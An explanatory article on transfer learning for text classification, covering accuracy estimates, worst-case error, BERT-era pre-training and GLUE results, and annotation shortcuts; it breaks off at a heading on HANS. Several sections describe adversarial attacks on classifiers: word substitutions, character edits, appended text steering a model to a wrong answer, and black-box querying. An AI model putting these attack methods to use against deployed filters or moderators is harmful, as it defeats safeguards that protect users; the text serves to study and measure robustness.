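# Transfer learning in natural language processing and the assumption of unmanipulated inputs

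## What a text classifier's accuracy figure measures

Text classification is the task in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, of giving a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, a moderation system picks out abusive comments, and a sentiment classifier decides whether a film review is favourable. Developers now build most text classifiers by transfer learning, which means they take a base model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text, and adapt it to the task.

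Researchers usually judge a text classifier by its accuracy, the share of test texts that it labels correctly. The test texts are ordinary ones that nobody has altered to cause a mistake. But a spammer has reason to alter a message until the filter lets it through, and accuracy on ordinary messages gives little idea of how often that will work.

### From a review to a label

Before a model can classify a review such as "Slow to start, but one of the best films she has made," a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the units that the model reads. The tokenizer usually keeps common words whole but may split a rarer word, such as "unwatchable," into several tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues built and attacked film-review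 classifiers in which each word started out as a list of 300 numbers.

The network turns these lists into one score per class. The simplest network that Jia and colleagues used averages the lists and passes the average through two layers of arithmetic, which throws away the order of the words. Larger networks let the numbers for each token depend on the words around it. Suppose the scores for this review come out at 1.5 for "positive" and −0.5 for "negative". A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

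$$p_{\text{positive}} = \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.88$$

The classifier outputs the more probable label, here "positive". With two classes, the label depends only on the gap between the scores, which is 2.0 here. A change of wording reverses the label only if it takes the gap below zero, so narrowing the gap to 0.1 still gives "positive".

Training changes the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in small steps to lower the average loss over all the labelled training texts. The loss for each text is commonly the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For the review above, the loss is about 0.13 if the correct label is "positive" and about 2.13 if it is "negative". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terms for the US National Institute of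 Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the standard sequence, in which developers normally test the model after training and before use.

The developer tests the classifier on texts held out of training, because a large network can memorise the texts it trained on. Each wrong label scores one and each right label scores zero. The training loss and the test score are both averages over texts as people happened to write them, so neither includes the other ways a reviewer could have worded the same opinion.

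### What 92% on 1,000 texts supports

The quantity that a test score estimates is the test error. Let D be a fixed distribution of texts x with correct labels y, and let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives. Then

$$\text{test error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big]$$

where the bracket equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. Put in words, it is the chance that the classifier mislabels a text drawn at random from D. If it labels 920 of 1,000 test texts correctly, the clean accuracy is 92% and the estimated test error 8%.

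A standard calculation estimates how far chance could have moved that figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error is then the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.92 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.86 percentage points, and the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, is about plus or minus 1.7 points. The test therefore supports a clean accuracy between 90.3% and 93.7%.

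On 100 texts the same formula gives plus or minus 5.3 points, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that intervals of this type tend to be too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. They can also be too narrow when items are related. In one reading-comprehension test, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that the standard error roughly tripled once he allowed for the grouping. A test set with thirty reviews of each film could have the same problem.

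The larger difficulty is generalizing from the sample to the texts that the classifier will process in use. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement, distinguishes two possible meanings of a score. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test items, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar items. Evaluators often report one number without making clear which they mean. A developer who expects 92% in use is referring to generalized accuracy and making two assumptions.

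Using test accuracy to predict a classifier's accuracy in use relies on two assumptions. The first is that the texts in use come from the same distribution D as the test texts, and the second is that nobody chose them with the classifier in mind. Strictly speaking, the first covers the second, but they fail in different ways. If a review site's audience changes, the distribution may no longer be D, but the developer can sample from the new one and measure accuracy again. If people write their texts in response to the classifier f, the distribution depends on f and changes whenever the developer changes the model. A new sample then reflects only what attackers had worked out when it was collected.

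Testing on 100,000 texts would shrink the margin of error to less than 0.2 percentage points, but the accuracy figure would still depend on both assumptions.

### Sampling and searching

An attacker does not draw texts at random, so the attacker's prospects call for a different quantity. For each text x, let S(x) be the set of versions that the rules of the attack permit, with x itself among them. The worst-case error is

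$$\text{worst-case error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big]$$

The maximum is 1 if the classifier mislabels any permitted version. A text therefore counts as safe only if the classifier labels every version correctly, and the worst-case error is never lower than the test error.

The definition is incomplete without a specified S(x). Jia and colleagues let the attacker replace any word in a review with one from a list of similar words, so that "best" could become "better" and "films" could become "movies". With up to eight substitutes per word, as in the earlier scheme on which they based their lists, a review with four replaceable words has up to 9⁴ = 6,561 versions. Reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, are much longer, and their median number of permitted versions was 10³¹. The formula also relies on the label y being correct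 for every member of S(x), which critics of particular attacks often dispute.

A worked example shows how far the two kinds of error can part company. Suppose a review has 5,000 permitted rewordings, and the classifier has a 0.1% chance of misreading each. Someone who samples rewordings at random will find the classifier 99.9% accurate, and after trying 100 of them has about a 90% chance of having seen no mistake at all. An attacker needs only one mistake. If the chances are independent, the probability that the classifier misreads at least one rewording is

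$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

or about 99.3%.

Treating the classifier's errors as independent is a simplification. Rewordings of one review share most of their words, so errors tend to cluster in particular reviews. In the extreme case, the classifier would misclassify every rewording of one review in a thousand and no rewordings of the rest. The average error rate would still be 0.1%, but the attacker would succeed against only 0.1% of reviews.

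Real attacks seem to fall between these extremes. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that choose directly among the answers they are offered. It counts success both per altered version and per original input, where one successful version is enough. One experiment created four versions of each input by appending different kinds of short text, each pushing the model towards a chosen wrong answer. Each addition alone overturned between 15.2% and 31.6% of the correct decisions of a model called Jev, with an average of 23%. At least one of the four worked on 46.3% of the inputs. If the four had succeeded independently, that figure would have been about 65%. Dependence between the attacks therefore lowered the combined success rate, but it was still twice the average for a single addition.

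### Three measures of an attack

Experimenters can rarely compute a worst-case error because they cannot run a classifier on 10³¹ versions of a review. Instead, they run an attack, which is a program that searches for a version the classifier gets wrong. They then report three figures.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Suppose again that it labels 920 of 1,000 correctly, and that an attacker manages to turn 690 of those 920 into errors. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attacker overturns, so 690/920, or 75%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that still get the right label afterwards: 230/1,000, or 23%. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who work on images, write down the identity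 that ties the three together:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

Here 0.92 × 0.25 = 0.23. The identity assumes that the attacker does not alter the 80 texts the classifier already misclassifies, and that these still count as errors.

A real attack gives similar results. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for a software library that runs such attacks, reports a test on 200 short film reviews. The classifier, a small network of an older type, got 157 of them right, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. An attack that alters characters inside words made it misclassify 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%. That left 29 of the 200 classified correctly, or 14.5%. Successful attacks changed about 15.5% of the words, or around three words in a review of average length (19 words). The sampling formula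 gives the 14.5% a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way for a sample of 200 reviews.

Published success rates need checking against their definitions because the denominator varies. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all the test texts, not just those the classifier got right before the attack. In the example with 1,000 texts, that convention gives 69% instead of 75% for the same attack. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), which concerns detectors of machine-written text, counts only machine-written texts, since an attacker has no reason to disguise the human ones. This is sensible for a detector, but the identity then holds only within the attacked class. If half of 1,000 texts are machine-written and the detector starts at 92% on both halves, a 75% success rate leaves it right on 575 texts overall instead of 230.

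Some papers, including *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), also report a performance drop rate, which is the relative fall in a model's score. In the running example, the drop rate for accuracy is (92 − 23)/92, or 75%, the same as the attack success rate. It therefore adds no information beyond the attack success rate when the attacker starts only from correct predictions.

Accuracy under attack also depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. When a search fails, either S(x) contains no version that the classifier misclassifies or the search missed it, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the accuracy under a perfect search. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) gives an example from document retrieval. The researchers attacked a model before and after training meant to harden it, using a search that kept the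 most promising altered texts at each step and built on them. When the search kept 8 texts, tried 8 variants of each and ran for at most 128 steps, the training seemed to cut the attack's success sharply. With 16 texts, 16 variants and up to 512 steps, which allowed about sixteen times as many candidates, the improvement looked much smaller.

### Noise, shift and manipulation

Texts in use can differ from test texts for several reasons, and each calls for its own measurement. One reason is accidental noise, which consists of ordinary typing errors and garbled characters. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments that imitated this noise by inserting misspellings people had really made, or by swapping letters and replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. Nobody chooses accidental typos for their effect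 on the classifier, so the average error over noisy texts is the right figure.

Natural shift occurs when the texts a classifier is used on differ from its training texts, but nobody designed the difference to cause errors. A classifier trained on film reviews may be applied to restaurant reviews, or to texts containing slang that appeared after it was trained. Average accuracy is still an adequate measure, provided it is calculated on a sample of the new texts.

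The maximum over S(x) is needed when manipulation is deliberate. The altered text may look no different from an accident. A misspelt "excellent" can come from a careless reviewer or from someone who tried forty spellings and kept the one that fooled the model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) emphasizes that an adversarial example matters because an adversary supplied it, and that the text itself need not be special. A low error rate on random typos therefore gives no assurance about typos that an adversary has chosen.

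What the attacker knows affects how quickly the search succeeds. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to the input would move the class scores most, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define the white-box case more broadly, as full knowledge of the system including its training data, and use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they require only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks serve mainly to test a system against the strongest opponent.

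An attacker with only black-box access can still learn a lot about a classifier. If the system returns probabilities along with its label, the attacker can watch the gap between the scores shrink from 2.0 to 1.4 to 0.3 and keep each change that helps. If it returns only the label, the attacker sees no change until the gap crosses zero. Goyal and colleagues describe another method, in which the attacker queries the system many times, trains a substitute model on the answers and attacks the substitute. The character-level attack in TextAttack's run works without access to the weights and needed fewer than 33 queries on average per flipped review.

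A classifier's worst-case error over a given S(x) does not depend on how much access an attacker has. The versions of x that the classifier misreads exist whether or not anyone can find them, and better access only brings the measured accuracy under attack closer to the true minimum. High accuracy against a black-box attacker limited to few queries therefore reflects the attacker's limits as well as the classifier's robustness.

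## How pre-training and fine-tuning raised benchmark scores

Until about 2018, developers of neural text classifiers usually started with random weights in every layer except the first. The first layer held an embedding for each word, which other researchers had computed from large amounts of text so that words used in similar contexts had similar embeddings. The rest of the network had to learn from the labelled examples of a single task how words combine to form meaning. Transfer learning replaced this approach within about two years because it let the whole network start from weights trained on general text.

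### Fixed word vectors and scarce labels

Older embeddings give a word the same vector in every sentence. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) uses the word "play" as an example. Its nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, included "game", "players" and "football". A classifier given a review of a Broadway play therefore started with a vector for "play" that suggested sport, and only the layers above the embedding could correct this.

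Researchers designed those upper layers separately for each problem. For textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, Peters and colleagues started with a network that encoded both sentences, compared them word by word, combined the comparisons in a further layer and condensed the result. Their sentiment network had a different design, so nothing learned in one network could be transferred to the other.

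Labels were also expensive because people had to write them. IMDB has 25,000 labelled training reviews, and TREC-6, a set of factual questions labelled by answer type, has about 5,500 examples. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) trained a classifier from scratch on these sets, and it mislabelled 9.9% of held-out reviews and 13.4% of held-out questions. Dai and Le (2015) had earlier tried transferring a whole network, but their method needed millions of documents from the task's own domain to work well.

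### Training on hidden words

Pre-training avoids the shortage of labeled data by taking its labels from the text itself. A program hides a word, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to make the hidden word more probable. The loss is the same cross-entropy that a classifier uses, with tens of thousands of possible labels instead of two.

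Take the sentence "my dog is hairy", an example from Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. Under the next-word objective, the model predicts "dog" from "my", then "is" from "my dog", then "hairy" from "my dog is". For a text of N tokens, training raises the product

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N)=\prod_{k=1}^{N}p(t_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

A left-to-right language model predicts every token, but only from the words before it. The masked-word objective lets the model use the words on both sides. In "my dog is hairy", for example, the program might replace "dog" with a marker for a missing word and have the model predict it from "my" and "is hairy". If training raises the probability the model gives "dog" from 0.02 to 0.2, the loss falls from 3.9 to 1.6.

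Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of tokens for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of the selected tokens with the [MASK] marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They used this mixture because the marker never occurs in the texts that a finished classifier processes, so training with markers alone would make the training input different from the input in use.

Most base models since 2018 have been transformers, networks built around self-attention, which replaces the numbers for each token with a weighted average of the numbers for the tokens around it. The network computes the weights from the tokens. After a dozen layers, the numbers for "play" depend on whether "Broadway" or "grounder" appears nearby. A model trained to predict the next word must block attention to later tokens, since it could otherwise copy the answer. A model trained to predict masked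 words can use attention in both directions, because masking removes the answer from the input. A transformer that works this way is called an encoder.

### From base model to classifier

A pre-trained encoder outputs numbers for every token but no verdict on a review. Devlin and colleagues put a special token at the front of each text and used its final embedding, C, to represent the whole. In the smaller version of their model, C has 768 numbers. For a task with K classes they added a single matrix W with K rows of 768 weights and computed

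$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

With two classes, W holds 1,536 new weights, while the base model has 110 million. The new weights start as random values, so the first predictions are no better than guesses. Fine-tuning runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts W and all 110 million pre-trained weights together.

Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pre-training. Devlin and colleagues pre-trained two models for a million steps each, with 256 stretches of text per step. This took four days per model, using 16 of Google's specialised chips for the smaller model and 64 for the larger. They then fine-tuned on each task with three passes over the labelled examples in batches of 32. For a set of 67,000 labelled film-review sentences, this is roughly 6,300 steps. Every fine-tuning result in their paper took an hour or less on one cloud machine.

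Full fine-tuning has a drawback for anyone with many tasks, because each needs its own copy of all the weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method from 2021 that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to some of the matrices. If W₀ is one of the base model's matrices, the adapted network uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 768 by 768 weights and an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in W₀. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model. Afterwards the developer can add BA into W₀, and the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

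An older method trains only small additions called adapter layers, which are inserted between the model's existing layers. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, compared adapters with full fine-tuning on two collections of language tasks, GLUE and the harder SuperGLUE. Full fine-tuning scored 83.3 on GLUE and 71.4 on SuperGLUE, while the best adapters scored 81.5 and 64.3. However, the researchers had merged each collection into one large training set, so the adapters had to learn more than they would for a single task.

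### Early results with few labels

ELMo, the model that Peters and colleagues published in February 2018, changed only the input to the old task-specific networks. They trained one recurrent network, which processes text a token at a time, to predict the next word, and another to predict the previous word, on about 30 million sentences. For each token k, they then gave the task's own network a weighted sum of what the layers produced:

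$$\mathrm{ELMo}_k=\gamma\sum_{j=0}^{2}s_j\,h_{k,j}$$

Here h with j = 0 is the token's context-free embedding, and the other two terms come from the layers above it. The task network learns the weights s and the scale γ. The pre-trained network's weights stayed fixed while the task network was trained.

Adding ELMo reduced the relative error on six tasks by between 6% and 25%. The reduction was near the bottom of that range for sentiment classification, where accuracy on a five-grade scale from very negative to very positive rose from 51.4% to 54.7%. ELMo reduced the need for labelled examples by more. In identifying who did what to whom in a sentence, a network with ELMo trained on 1% of the examples did about as well as the same network without ELMo trained on 10%.

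Howard and Ruder's method, ULMFiT, transferred the entire network in three stages. They first trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, then continued the same training on texts from the task, and finally added classification layers and used the labels. ULMFiT's error on the IMDB test set was 4.6%, compared with 5.9% for the best earlier system.

In its best-known result, ULMFiT used 100 labelled reviews, plus 50,000 unlabelled ones in the middle stage of training, to match a classifier trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews. With the 100 labelled reviews alone, it matched a classifier trained on ten times as many. For news articles sorted by topic, the factor was 20 with labelled examples alone and 50 with 100,000 unlabelled articles as well. A company with a large archive of customer emails but little money for annotators is in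 the more favourable position, because it has unlabelled text to train on.

Which stage mattered more depended on the task. On IMDB, leaving out Wikipedia raised the error on held-out reviews from 5.0% to 5.6%, while leaving out the training stage on the reviews' own text raised it to 7.0%. On TREC-6, Wikipedia mattered more, because the dataset's few thousand one-line questions contain too little text to learn much English from. Leaving out Wikipedia raised the error from 5.7% to 10.7%, while leaving out the task-text stage raised it only to 6.4%.

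Howard and Ruder also found that the network easily lost what it had learned during pre-training. Fine-tuning all the classifier's layers at once, at a single learning rate, gave an error of 6.9% on IMDB. They reduced it to 5.0% by training the lower layers more slowly, unfreezing the layers one at a time from the top, and raising and then lowering the learning rate. Later models had less need of these techniques. Raffel and colleagues found that a transformer scored slightly lower when its layers were unfrozen gradually than with ordinary fine-tuning.

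### GPT, BERT and the GLUE benchmark

By 2018 researchers wanted a single score to show whether a base model was useful for many tasks. The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) provided one by averaging results on nine English datasets. Its organisers publish the training examples, keep the test labels private, and score the predictions researchers submit. For eight of the datasets, the table shows the best results before GPT, GPT's results, and the larger BERT model's results, as Devlin and colleagues report them.

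| Dataset | What the system decides | Training examples | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 363,000 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 108,000 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 92.7 |
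| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are in meaning | 5,700 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news are paraphrases | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |

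Some of the scores are accuracies, but those for CoLA and STS-B are correlations, and those for QQP and MRPC are F1 scores. The F1 score combines the share of true paraphrases that a system finds with the share of its reported paraphrases that are correct.

GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, was a transformer trained to predict the next word in a collection of books and then fine-tuned in full. BERT followed in October with the masked-word objective and scored 80.5 on the official leaderboard, 7.7 points above GPT's 72.8. The official average includes a ninth dataset, WNLI. For that dataset, BERT's developers submitted the more common label for every item instead of the model's predictions. Without WNLI, the averages are 82.1 for BERT, 75.1 for GPT and 74.0 for the best earlier systems.

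The gains were uneven across tasks. On SST-2, the only sentiment task in the collection, BERT scored 1.7 points higher than the best system before GPT, but GPT scored lower than that system. Gains were much larger on CoLA and RTE, where a network trained from scratch has only a few thousand examples to learn from. On SST-2, earlier networks had 67,000 labelled sentences to learn from and were already right more than 90% of the time.

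### Passing the human baselines

GLUE's human baseline is 87.1, the score of crowd workers who had received brief instructions for each task. Systems passed it in mid-2019. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott et al., 2019) lists three systems above the baseline on the leaderboard of 25 July 2019: MT-DNN at 87.6, XLNet at 88.4 and RoBERTa at 88.5. All three scores come from ensembles, which combine the predictions of several fine-tuned models. RoBERTa's ensembles used five to seven models per task, so its eight-point lead over the single BERT model overstates the difference between the two underlying models.

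SuperGLUE was released in 2019 because models had little room left to improve on GLUE. Its eight harder tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, finding the noun that an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. T5, a model from Raffel and colleagues, came within a point of the human baseline of 89.8 in October 2019, and systems from Microsoft and Google passed it in January 2021.

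Passing such a baseline means that a system agreed with the reference labels more often than the people the organisers tested did. Sampling error can also be large. On SWAG, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence, BERT scored 86.3% and a human expert 85.0%, but the expert answered only 100 items, so the usual margin of error on the expert's score is about 7 points either way. CB, a SuperGLUE dataset, has 56 validation examples. When Raffel and colleagues trained the same model ten times, its F1 score on those examples had a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

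### What the ablations tested

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure the effect. In the simplest one, Raffel and colleagues skipped pre-training and trained their standard network on the tasks from random weights, for as many steps as they normally used for fine-tuning. The GLUE score fell from 83.3 to 66.2 and the SuperGLUE score from 71.4 to 53.0. Across ten repetitions of the full procedure, the standard deviation was less than half a point on either benchmark, so chance cannot explain drops this large.

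Devlin and colleagues tested the value of context on both sides of a word. They trained two models on the same text with the same settings, one to predict masked words and the other to predict the next word from only the words to its left. On held-out examples, the left-to-right model scored 9 points lower on the MRPC paraphrase task and 1.8 points lower on MNLI, but only half a point lower on SST-2 (92.1% against 92.6%). Two-sided context therefore seems to account for little of BERT's improvement over GPT in sentiment classification. The comparison covered fine-tuned models with 110 million weights and did not test much larger models trained to predict the next word.

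BERT's second pre-training task was to predict whether two stretches of text were neighbours in the original document. Devlin and colleagues reported that accuracy on QNLI fell from 88.4% to 84.9% without it. Liu and colleagues dropped the task and found results as good or slightly better. They suspect that Devlin and colleagues had removed the task but still fed the model pairs of text fragments, whereas their own inputs were filled with continuous text. Later encoders, including ModernBERT, have mostly dropped the task.

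BERT's accuracy rose with each increase in network size that Devlin and colleagues tested. On SST-2, it reached 88.4% with 3 layers, 92.9% with 12 layers, and 93.7% with 24 wider layers. Over the same range, accuracy on MRPC rose from 79.8% to 87.8%, even though MRPC has only about 3,600 training examples. This was surprising because researchers at the time expected large networks to overfit small datasets. Devlin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the small number of weights that fine-tuning trains from scratch, but this is a hypothesis that they did not test by varying that number separately.

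RoBERTa is itself a long ablation. It keeps BERT's architecture and masked-word objective and changes the training procedure. The steps are cumulative, and the scores are on held-out development examples:

| Training | Text | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 13 GB | 86.6 | 93.7 |
| RoBERTa, 100,000 steps | 16 GB | 89.0 | 95.3 |
| with more text | 160 GB | 89.3 | 95.6 |
| with 500,000 steps | 160 GB | 90.2 | 96.4 |

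The two text sizes in the top rows describe the same books and Wikipedia articles, cleaned and counted differently. More than half the improvement on both tasks came before Liu and colleagues added any text. They credit their design choices, but the model in the second row also used more computation. It trained on batches of about 8,000 sequences for 100,000 steps, or roughly 800 million sequences, while BERT processed 256 million, most of them shorter. The improvement therefore reflects both better settings and longer training. Liu and colleagues point out a similar limit in the next step, where the new text was both larger and more varied.

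Raffel and colleagues separated some of these factors by keeping the amount of training at about 34 billion tokens while reducing the amount of distinct text. The GLUE score fell from 83.3 to 82.9 when they repeated 500 million tokens 64 times, and to 76.3 when they repeated 8 million tokens 4,096 times. The lower score was still ten points above the score without pre-training, so a large part of the benefit came from a small amount of text. The quality of the text also mattered. An uncleaned web collection of 6.1 terabytes, which contained many menus, error messages and duplicates, gave a score of 81.5, nearly two points lower than the 745 gigabytes that remained after cleaning.

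Pre-training on text similar in subject to the test can help more than pre-training on a larger amount of text. Using Wikipedia and books instead of web pages raised the share of exact matches on one reading-comprehension test from 26% to 51%. Fiction was the largest source of that test's passages. The share of tokens hidden during pre-training had a limited effect. The GLUE score stayed within half a point when Raffel and colleagues hid 10%, 15% or 25% of the tokens, and fell by two points at 50%. The SuperGLUE score varied somewhat more, from 69.6 at 10% to 71.4 at 15%.

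These experiments show which ingredients raise scores, but not what a model has learned when its score goes up. Howard and Ruder suggest that predicting words forces a network to represent grammar, sentiment and links between distant parts of a text. Raffel and colleagues loosely describe general-purpose knowledge that ranges from spelling to the fact that a tuba will not fit in most backpacks. Peters and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They used ELMo's upper layer to choose the dictionary sense of words in context and scored 69.0, against 65.9 for always picking the most common sense. The network therefore contained information about word senses, but this does not prove that a fine-tuned sentiment classifier relies on such information, because a classifier can also score well by exploiting accidental regularities in a dataset.

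### ModernBERT and prompted classifiers

For some years, developers concentrated on large language models trained to predict the next word and gave encoders little attention. ModernBERT, which Answer.AI, LightOn and their collaborators released in December 2024, applied later advances to the older design. It comes in versions of 149 and 395 million weights and is still trained to predict masked words. Its training used 2 trillion tokens of text and code, about as many as RoBERTa processed and fifteen times as many as BERT did. It accepts up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512, so it can classify a long contract or email thread in one piece. It improved on earlier encoders more in input length and speed than in GLUE scores, where the larger version remained slightly behind DeBERTaV3, an encoder from 2021.

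A prompted classifier needs no fine-tuning. The developer writes an instruction such as "Decide whether this review is positive or negative and answer with one word", adds the review, and sends both to a large language model. The prompt may include a few labelled examples, but the model's weights don't change. T5 was a step in this direction, since it was fine-tuned to write its answer as a word instead of using an added layer. A model that writes its answer can produce one that isn't on the list of labels. Raffel and colleagues counted such answers as errors, though they never observed one. The developer of a prompted classifier must instead decide how to handle them.

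With prompting, a developer can start without labelled examples and change the categories by editing a sentence. The disadvantage is the amount of computation. A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes. Suppose a review has 200 tokens and the instruction adds 100. A language model that uses 15 billion weights per token then needs about 150 times as much arithmetic as an encoder with 150 million weights, even before it writes its answer.

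*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted commercial models on IMDB, SST-2, AG News (news articles sorted by topic), and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries sorted by type). The prompted models were less accurate than the encoders or only marginally more accurate. They cost up to a hundred times as much at scale and took longer, especially in the slowest cases.

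The choice of tasks favours the encoders. All four have fixed labels and at least 25,000 training examples, and all were nearly solved before prompting became common. In 2018, ULMFiT's test error was 4.6% on IMDB, 5.0% on AG News and 0.8% on DBpedia, and a year later RoBERTa correctly classified 96.4% of SST-2's development sentences. A stronger model could improve on these results only slightly. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* makes a good case for the smaller model when a business has plenty of labels and millions of texts to sort. The four datasets do not show which model suits a developer who has thirty examples or whose categories change every month.

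### Ordinary test texts

GLUE's private test labels stop researchers from fitting a model to the answers, but the test texts are still ordinary, and most come from the same collections as the training examples. Half of MNLI's test set comes from kinds of writing missing from its training examples, which makes that half a modest test of natural shift. BERT scored 85.9% on it and 86.7% on the other half.

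The ninth dataset, WNLI, is unusual because its validation examples are, according to Raffel and colleagues, slightly altered copies of training examples with the opposite label, so a system that relies on overall resemblance will tend to get them wrong. When BERT appeared, every trained system on the leaderboard had scored below the 65.1% achievable by always giving the more common answer. RoBERTa later reached 89.0%, after its developers recast the task as a choice between candidate nouns. But the alterations in WNLI change the correct answer, and nobody selected them by testing them on the classifier being evaluated. RoBERTa's 96.4% on SST-2 is likewise its clean accuracy, measured on sentences that film reviewers wrote with no classifier in mind.

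## Shortcuts in the training data and added text that exploits them

Suppose most favourable reviews in a training set happen to mention one actor. A classifier can then lower its loss by treating the actor's name as praise, and its test score will not suffer as long as the test reviews come from the same collection. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. An attacker can exploit it by adding the name to a hostile review, which can push the classifier towards a favourable label without changing the opinion the review expresses.

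### Why training rewards any predictive cue

Training lowers the average loss, and the loss does not depend on why a cue predicts the label. Take textual entailment, MNLI's three-way task, in which the first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second the hypothesis. Imagine 1,000 training pairs with the word "nobody" in the hypothesis, of which 900 are contradictions and 50 belong to each of the other classes. An untrained model that gives every label a probability of one third has a loss of 1.10 on each pair. If training teaches it only to answer "contradiction" with probability 0.9 whenever "nobody" appears, and to split the rest evenly, the average loss on these pairs falls to

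$$0.9\times(-\ln 0.9)+0.1\times(-\ln 0.05)\approx 0.39$$

The model now labels 90% of these pairs correctly without using the premise. Comparing the two sentences would lower the loss further, but almost two thirds of the possible reduction has already come from one word.

### Scoring well on half of each pair

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for such cues in two real datasets, MNLI and the older SNLI. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier cannot check whether a hypothesis follows from or contradicts its premise, so it should do no better than one that always gives the most common label.

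| Test set | Always the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same kinds of writing as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other kinds of writing | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The cues came from how people produced the data. For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote that at least three people were on the dock, that the woman was selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and that she was not taking money for them. Many workers removed detail to get a true sentence, added a purpose to get a possible one, and added a negation to get a false one. "Sleeping" became a sign of contradiction because it conflicts with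 almost any activity, and "cat" did too, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were of the "might be true" kind.

Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artefacts. Entailment datasets other than SNLI and MNLI have them too. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) summarises results from Poliak and colleagues, who found that hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten entailment datasets.

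A hypothesis-only score shows that the cues are available, but a model that also has the premise might not use them. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. They then tested three models that use both sentences. The most accurate scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. Some of the gap may arise because the hard part also contains ambiguous or unusual pairs. The model must have been using the premise as well as the cues, because 72.7% is far above the one third expected from guessing.

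### HANS and the word-overlap rule

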